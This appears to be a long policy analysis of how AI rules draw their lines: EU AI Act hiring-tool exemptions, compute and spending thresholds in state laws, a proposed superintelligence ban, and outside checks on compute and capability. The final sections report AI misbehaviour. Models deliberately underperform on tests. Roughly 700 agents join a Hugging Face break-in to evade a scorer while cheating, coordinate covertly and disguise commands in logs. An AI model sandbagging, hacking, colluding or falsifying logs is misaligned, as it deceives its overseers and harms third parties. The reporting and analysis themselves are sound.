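Search is harder to classify. The Commission's exempt tool puts CVs into a database that recruiters can search. In another example, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and a high-risk tool searches websites and the agency's own CV databases for matches and produces a shortlist. If a recruiter searches Pell's database for accountants with five years' experience and gets 12 names, both examples seem to fit.

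Pell could argue that the recruiter chose the criteria and the software only looked up facts. The argument for the stricter label is that recruiters may never look at the applicants the search leaves out. If the software makes a clerical mistake, such as misreading the dates on a foreign CV, the applicant disappears from the results and may miss out on a job, probably without anyone noticing.

### How often the classification is unclear

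In 2023 appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems under a draft of the Act. It rated 18 percent as high-risk, 42 percent as not high-risk and 40 percent as unclear, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been from 18 to 58 percent. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because legislators had not yet agreed on the four grounds and the Commission had not published its examples.

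Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise under the final text or published a test in which several lawyers independently classified the same real products. Later studies give only indirect evidence.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classify AI systems using an online questionnaire. Researchers watched the first 11 participants. Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, only half agreed they felt confident classifying a system with the questionnaire alone. Of the 67 who later worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Their most common complaint was about the product route, where they had to know whether other EU laws required an outside assessment. The study didn't measure how often people chose the right answer, so even confident users may have been wrong.

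Many companies will use free online checkers instead. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these and collected 48 reports from eight of them, covering six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool. They found that results were inconsistent and that some reports gave a plausible risk label without establishing the facts behind it. They warned that such tools could create a false sense of compliance. One of the checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so errors in a popular checker could affect many companies.

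AI classifiers do reasonably well on simple cases. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system identified 88 percent of the high-risk scenarios, and 82 percent of the scenarios it labeled high-risk were in fact high-risk. But the researchers had generated the scenarios for the test, and real product descriptions are likely to be vaguer and more flattering.

People with legal training also disagree about compliance with the Act. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six law students, law graduates and lawyers judged whether technical documents complied with it, with three reading each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They judged compliance rather than classification, so the figure suggests only that expert readers of the Act often differ.

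The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. The final version won't be binding, though national authorities will probably follow it.

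### The dispute over the register

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, would keep the duty to document an exemption but drop the duty to register it. The Commission argued that exempt systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden", according to the text reproduced by Fernández Hernández (2025).

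This argument holds only if providers have exempted the right systems, which a register would help others check. An entry should also take little work compared with the assessment, which the provider has already written.

The Commission had a better case for trivial products. In its examples, a tool that emails applicants to acknowledge their application counts as a listed use and needs an exemption. A company with dozens of such tools would have to register every one. Trivial entries would also make the doubtful ones harder to find.

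For some companies, public attention is probably the larger drawback of registering. Rivals, journalists and regulators may ask questions about a public entry. Companies may reasonably see this scrutiny as a burden, but enabling it is the main reason to have a public register.

The EU's data protection regulators advised against the deletion in a joint opinion in January 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both restored the duty in their versions of the amendments. The European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the final regulation, which has been in force since 27 July, though the Commission had argued nearly the opposite eight months earlier.

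The compromise shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the EU countries where the system is available. They still have to enter their contact details, the system's name and purpose, the ground they rely on and whether the system is still on the market.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, acknowledged that the deal had stopped a major rollback but said Parliament and the Council should not have agreed to it. It objected that the shorter form would make AI systems hard to track across countries. An official in Portugal, for instance, could find Pell's entry without learning whether Pell sells its software there.

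Losing the reasons from the public register may matter more. Pell can now enter "narrow procedural task" without explaining why a searchable database of applicants counts as one. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but applicants and journalists have no such right. The change seems to save Pell little by comparison, because it still has to write down its reasons.

### Challenging an exemption

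National authorities can use the database to choose which exempted systems to examine under Article 80. They can start from the provider's assessment, which has to describe the system's purpose, identify the ground for the exemption, and explain why the use is on the list and why the system doesn't profile anyone.

The provider must write this assessment before it sells the system, which makes it harder to invent a justification later. If Pell's assessment describes a filing tool but Pell advertises "your ten best applicants", an official has good reason to test the software.

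If an authority finds that the exemption does not apply, Pell has to correct the problem throughout the EU. If Pell built the software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would normally handle the case. A national authority could ask the office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it intended to. The office must publish any decision that a company broke the rules, so the public would learn about a successful challenge.

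A provider that deliberately misclassifies its system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. If Pell is a small company with €20 million in turnover, its maximum fine would be €600,000.

If Pell were accused of deliberately misclassifying the search feature, it could defend itself well by citing the Commission's own example of a searchable database. It would have almost no defense for the ranking feature, which the Commission plainly classifies as high-risk.

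None of this can happen to Pell soon, because the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The registration duty depends on those rules, so providers presumably don't have to register exemptions until then either. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Pell could start selling its ranking software to private employers in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without following the high-risk rules. But software companies update their products often, and a major redesign would end the exemption.

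### What the register can and cannot reveal

Once providers have to register exemptions, outsiders will at least see who claims them. A rival that has paid to bring its own ranking software into compliance could find Pell's entry, recognize a similar product and complain to the authority. Employers can also look up a tool before buying it, which the European Commission encourages. Researchers could count how often providers rely on each ground, and authorities could look for patterns, such as a company that exempts all its hiring tools.

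But an entry contains only the provider's own account. Pell could truthfully describe both its copying tool and its ranking tool as software that "organizes applications for recruiters", although only the copying tool qualifies for an exemption. Someone has to examine the software or the documents behind the entry to tell them apart.

The register also doesn't list which private employers use an exempt tool. A rejected applicant who found Pell's entry would still not know whether Pell's software had played any part in the decision. The Act puts entries for exempt systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read, and people affected by these systems may have few other ways to learn about them.

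Some providers will never register. They may not have heard of the Act, may ignore it, or may decide that their system isn't on the list. That decision can be correct. For example, the European Commission considers software that helps job seekers find suitable vacancies to be off the list because the job seeker controls it. But since a provider owes neither an assessment nor a register entry for a system that is off the list, one that wants to avoid attention does better to argue that its system is off the list than to claim an exemption.

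A product's absence from the EU register is therefore as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York. Officials could still collect advertisements for hiring software, look up each product in the register, and ask the provider why if it is listed neither as high-risk nor as exempt.

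## Other ways to draw the line

Pell's search feature is hard to classify because the EU's test depends on whether software judges applicants or only organizes facts about them. Legislators could avoid some such disputes by choosing a different test. An ideal test would give a company and its critics the same answer, cover the riskiest systems, and prevent companies from avoiding coverage by rearranging their paperwork. No design proposed so far meets all three criteria well.

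### What a threshold can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure, with examples from other fields:

| Measure | Example from another field | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | US businesses with at most 10 employees are exempt from keeping some injury logs | Number of staff |
| Cost | Factories that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Computing cost of training |
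| The model | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a test of finding software flaws |
| Impact | Online platforms with 45 million EU users have extra duties | Number of commercial users |

The working group recommends starting with the measure that matches the law's purpose. If legislators want to spare startups, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If they want to stop people from misusing a dangerous capability, they can test models for that capability. Laws on frontier AI usually have both aims, so a single measure is unlikely to be enough.

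The easiest measures to check tend to be the least informative about danger. An official can look up revenue in a company's accounts, but revenue doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A test of weapons knowledge would be more informative, but a developer has little reason to try hard for a high score that would bring it extra duties.

### Thresholds based on the company

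In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier models rather than individual models. The trigger might be a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

Applying duties to a company as a whole would remove several of the disputes in earlier sections. Nobody would have to decide whether a new version counts as a separate model or whether to count the computing behind its practice problems. The duties could also cover models that a company never sells, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face.

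The main objection to a threshold based on company size is that a small company may build a dangerous model. *The California Report* gives DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also be relatively small by conventional measures such as number of staff. A size threshold could miss all of them and include a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

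This objection is strongest against general measures of size. Spending on AI is a better measure because it would include a lab with few staff and enormous training runs, and exclude a supermarket chain with a chatbot. A Michigan bill takes this approach and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. But a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply would still not be covered, and this will become more likely as training becomes more efficient.

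A spending test also creates new disputes. If an investor gives a developer free use of its chips in return for shares, the two sides could put almost any price on the deal. A company could also move an expensive project to a sister company, unless the law counts affiliates' spending together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue.

### Combined tests and the state laws

SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the previous year. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers this scope clear and narrow.

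A law that covers only companies meeting two conditions is less likely to cover a company by mistake, but a company can stay out by failing either one. A lab that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing could train the world's most powerful model and still have only the lighter duties. The revenue test also lags. If a developer's revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, its heavier duties don't start until 2028.

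Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Larkin trains many mid-sized models. Moss trained one very large model in 2025 and now spends most of its money on marketing.

| | Larkin | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million | 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million |
| Spending on AI in the past year | $130 million | $40 million |
| Revenue in the past year | $80 million | $200 million |
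| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with the lighter duties |
| Michigan's bill | Covered | Not covered |

Neither company is near a threshold, and their accountants could easily classify them. The two states would still regulate different companies, because Michigan's test is based on a company's recent spending and the other state's is based on the largest model the company has ever trained. Michigan's test seems better for identifying companies that are active now, but Moss may still be selling the more dangerous model.

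New York's legislators also considered a broader test. According to Reason Foundation, their bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations or cost about $100 million to train, and some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. The law New York eventually adopted is closer to California's SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues say inspired the frameworks in both New York and Illinois.

Illinois differs more in what it requires. Fortune (2026) reported that developers there must have an independent auditor review whether they follow their own policies. Classification therefore matters more in Illinois, because a developer that wrongly treats itself as exempt also avoids an audit that might have exposed its other failures.

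Reason Foundation warned that if five or ten more states adopted their own definitions, developers would struggle to comply with all of them. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationwide, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. A national definition would put Larkin and Moss in the same position everywhere. But if Congress set the threshold in the wrong place, no state law could cover what it missed unless Congress let the states go further.

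California can still influence how its own test works. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The statute sets the numbers, so without new legislation officials are mostly limited to deciding how to apply them. For example, they could publish a position on whether a company like Harrow has to count the computing used to make training data.

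The EU combines measures more loosely. When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the size of the model and its training data, the cost or duration of training, energy use, benchmark results and the model's reach. A model's reach can be high because it has at least 10,000 registered business users or because of its number of registered end users.

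A list like this reflects risk better than a single number, because the Commission can designate a model that was cheap to train but is very capable or widely used. A company also can't escape designation just by reducing one figure. But the Act doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so a company can't predict the result. This uncertainty is tolerable because only the Commission applies the list, and the duties start when it designates a model. If companies classified themselves with the list, each could emphasize the criteria that favored it, much as New York's employers can decide how much weight to give a score.

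### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains the most ambitious capability threshold so far. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules.

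It would be difficult to prove that a system could disempower humanity, and the proof might come too late to be useful. The bill therefore also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

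This list is much more closely tied to the feared harms than a compute threshold is. It is also hard to avoid, because a single trait is enough to bring a system under the ban, which covers developing, possessing or funding the system, even if the company uses it only internally. The ban would therefore have covered the research model in the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside most existing duties.

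The bill's weak point is its wording. Reason, a magazine published by Reason Foundation, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs have already developed. The best evidence for this is that the sponsors, when they introduced the bill, attributed two of its listed traits to today's models, which they said "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

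Defenders could read "automate the process" as automating all of AI research, which would make a model that does only part of the work legal, but the sponsors' own description makes that reading harder to defend. The alternative, "greatly accelerate", is no clearer. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research, and notes that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly". The trait of deceiving humans may be even broader, since almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game.

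Vagueness matters more here than in SB 53, because violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Reason* points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is forbidden. A company would have a strong incentive to challenge the definition in court, and the ban might be least certain to hold up against the systems its sponsors worry about most.

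The sponsors have serious reasons for acting early. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover its breach. It also says that all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. That is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. But the sponsors' broader point, that a company making such a promise also decides when it applies, is convincing. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

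Sanders and Casar may not think it is a mistake to include existing models. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of AI companies agree, including an OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill. But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The bill should plainly ban today's most capable models if the sponsors want that, and otherwise it should use narrower traits.

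Sanders and Casar have already narrowed the definition in their bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and critics could have argued at once about whether Astra met that definition. The version Stan describes requires a system to beat humans in most domains.

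Legislators could improve the precursor list in a similar way by tying each trait to a test. For hacking, the new department could specify a set of well-defended systems and how many a model must break into without help to count as having the trait. The department would have to replace the tests often, as OpenAI has had to do with its own, but a company could use them to check whether it was breaking the law before any prosecution.

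As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower bill would have fewer traits to dispute, but legislators would still have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason.

### Procedures for settling doubt

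Even a well-drafted threshold will have borderline cases, so it helps to have a quick way to settle them. One is an advance ruling, in which a company describes its system and an official decides whether the rule applies before the company acts. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for products that might be either drugs or medical devices. If the agency doesn't answer a request within 60 days, the company's recommended classification stands.

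Advance rulings work best for disputes about what a rule means. Before training Tern, Harrow could have asked California whether the 10^25 operations used to produce its practice problems would count. The state could then have published the answer without Harrow's name, as US tax authorities do with private rulings, so other developers could learn from it. OpenAI could also have asked whether its framework required misalignment safeguards before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely.

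A ruling should lapse if the company's description of its model was false. If Harrow understated its computing, for example, the state would have approved a model that doesn't exist. The FDA's rule about silence would also be dangerous for frontier AI, because an understaffed office could exempt a powerful model by missing a deadline. It would be safer to treat silence as a decision that the system is covered.

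Advance rulings don't help when the threshold itself is out of date. Reason Foundation notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, after four years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones legislators meant to cover.

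Scheduled reviews can correct this, but their effect depends on who can act on them. California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but the legislature can ignore them. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. A US Senate bill from 2025 falls between the two. According to Congress Docket, it sets the threshold at 10^26 operations but lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. Letting an agency change the definition is faster, but it also gives companies and politicians another body to pressure.

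Reviewers should also be free to replace the measure, as *The California Report* recommends. If developers get more of a model's abilities from the computing it uses while answering questions, no training-compute threshold will work for long. To avoid new disputes, legislators could apply each change only to models whose training starts after a set date.

Another option is to make companies comply while they contest a classification, as the EU does under its compute threshold. This isn't suitable for duties whose effects can't be reversed. Harrow would lose little if it kept records for six months and then won its challenge, but winning wouldn't undo the publication of an embarrassing safety report or the decision to abandon a training run.

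### Choosing a default when nobody is sure

Whether a disputed system should be covered in the meantime depends on how likely it is to be over the threshold and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an official estimates that Harrow's next model, Finch, took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, with a standard error of 1.9 × 10^25. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 30 percent chance that Finch is over California's threshold.

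Suppose also that a decision will take a year. If Finch is under the threshold and Harrow has to comply anyway, Harrow wastes $3 million. If Finch is over the threshold and Harrow doesn't comply, the public loses protection worth $10 million more than it would have cost Harrow to provide.

| Default for the year | Chance that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch is covered | 70 percent | $3 million | $2.1 million |
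| Finch is not covered | 30 percent | $10 million | $3.0 million |

Covering Finch is the better default, even though it is probably under the threshold. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a system is over the threshold, covering it is better when:

*p* × cost of wrongly leaving it out > (1 − *p*) × cost of wrongly including it

If a system has a 30 percent chance of meeting the threshold, including it is the better default only if wrongly leaving it out costs at least 2.3 times as much as wrongly including it. If the lost protection were worth only $5 million, leaving Finch out would have an expected cost of $1.5 million and would be the better default.

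That result depends on the dispute lasting a year either way, which is unlikely. If Harrow has to comply in the meantime, it will probably hand over its logs quickly, and the state might decide in six months. Otherwise, Harrow might drag the dispute out for two years. With the lower figure of $5 million a year, covering Finch becomes the better default, because its expected cost is $1.05 million (70 percent of $3 million for half a year), compared with $3 million for leaving it out (30 percent of $5 million for two years).

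It could switch back if officials were slow. If Harrow had to comply for three years before getting an answer, the expected waste would be $6.3 million. A duty to comply while contesting therefore needs a deadline for the official's decision as well.

The costs in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, especially for rare disasters. Adding them up also treats a dollar lost by Harrow the same as a dollar of harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who objects to that should give more weight to wrongly leaving a system out.

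Legislators can also set different defaults for different duties. Notifying the state and preserving training logs might cost Harrow $50,000. If there is a 30 percent chance that Finch meets the threshold, requiring these steps is worthwhile when wrongly leaving Finch out would cost the public more than about $117,000. Halting a training run might cost $200 million, which would raise that figure to about $467 million. A law could therefore require notices and records from every developer whose estimate is near the threshold, and reserve the most expensive duties for systems that an official has classified.

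## Independent checks of compute and capability

Requiring Harrow to keep training records for Finch would achieve little if nobody outside the company could check them. As of late 2026, no regulator appears to routinely verify developers' compute figures. Outsiders can test a model's capabilities only as thoroughly as the developer or a legal order allows.

### Checking a compute figure

The developer has the most detailed evidence. Its training logs record how many tokens the model processed, how many chips were running and what share of their peak speed they reached. An inspector can use them to estimate the total twice, once from the model's size and data and once from the hardware, and ask about any large gap. The logs would be enough to test Harrow's claim that the chips training Tern averaged 38 percent of peak speed, not 42, but they would not reveal work that Harrow had left out,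 such as generating practice problems on another cluster. The inspector would need a list of everything the company's chips were doing at the time to find that work.

Outsiders rarely see records of training compute. METR reviewed internal data on it during an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR was studying how fast the company's models were improving, and it does not appear to have checked any total against a legal threshold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute as an example of commercially sensitive information and explains why the company shows some data to evaluators but not to the public.

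Cloud providers bill customers for the chips they rent, so they have records separate from the developer's. These records usually don't show what the chips were doing, so they can't distinguish training a model from running one for customers. But they can be used to calculate the most computation the rented chips could have done. On chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours. A developer that rented 10 million chip-hours and owns no chips cannot have crossed it.

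The ceiling is much less useful when a developer splits its training among cloud providers. Suppose Harrow rents 24 million chip-hours from each of three providers. Even at full speed, each provider's chips could have performed only 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so each provider could truthfully certify that its share was below the 10^26 threshold. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, the three shares would total 1.04 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Only someone with all three bills could discover this, and chips that Harrow owns would not appear on any bill. If a second company generates the training data, officials also have to decide whether its work belongs in Harrow's total.

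California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Some researchers propose building the reporting into the hardware. Each chip would keep a tamper-resistant count of the computation it performs, and the developer would regularly store a digital fingerprint of the partly trained model. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next fingerprint. This would link the computation to a particular model, and inspectors could add up the counts from several sites.

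Regulators can't yet rely on chips to measure the total compute used in a training run. Some chips now on sale can supply cryptographic evidence that they are genuine and run approved software, but this doesn't establish the total. A chip-based count would also miss any older chips without the feature. Large runs are hard to repeat exactly, which makes it difficult to check a total by rerunning them. For now, a regulator that wants to check a total has to get the developer's logs and compare them with bills and purchase records.

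### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has that capability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it. For example, a model may fail a task that it could finish if it had a way to run code. Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". METR said it was given relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

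Chance also affects test results. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row. An attacker who makes 200 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test, as Apollo Research found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did. If a model can recognize a test, its behavior in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is training it or using it internally.

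Two assessors can reach different ratings from the same results. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able but unwilling. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 35 and fails 25. Its score is 75 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures and 62 percent if they are left out. With a threshold of 70 percent, only an assessor who counts refusals as successes would classify the model as dangerous.

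### Anthropic and METR on the same evidence

Anthropic and METR disagreed in 2026 about a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the faster improvement, rather than, for example, a larger supply of chips.

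In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

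METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. However, it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

METR's separate measurement left open whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Bot Mutiny reported. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently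 meet" the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how sure it has to be. It can say it is still below the threshold if the standard is a best estimate of at least two, but it has crossed if it has to act whenever it cannot rule out a factor of two. More access would not necessarily have produced agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

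An assessor can also agree with a rating but reject the case for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Such a review is useful even if the classification stays the same, because it shows which parts of a company's argument an outsider could not defend.

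### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material.

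These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Before writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. The review drew only on the company's internal report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organizations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ in scope and in what the assessors may publish:

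| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
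| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | Independent publication, subject to redactions and possible delay |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
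| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

None of the published terms lets an assessor overrule a company's classification. OpenAI has described outside evaluations as a supplement to its own under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) keeps responsibility for safety with Anthropic.

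OpenAI's four assessments also mostly concern alignment and monitoring. They might have helped in February, when critics accused OpenAI of using GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. But they are not designed to determine whether a model's hacking ability is High or Critical, so a dispute like the one over the July research model could happen again even with all four assessments in place.

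Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

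Two of the restrictions could hide information the public would want to know. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI used only internally, such as the July research model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not publish the result. The other restriction concerns conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

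Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but said they fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The pilots are short, though, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had already spent six days at OpenAI's offices that summer on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could redact anything that was not public. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete data after they had pointed out gaps.

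The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after recognizing that it was outside their task. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that it would not catch them cheating.

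In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small. Even so, an assessor who relies on activity logs to judge what a model can do has to consider that the model may have altered the logs.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

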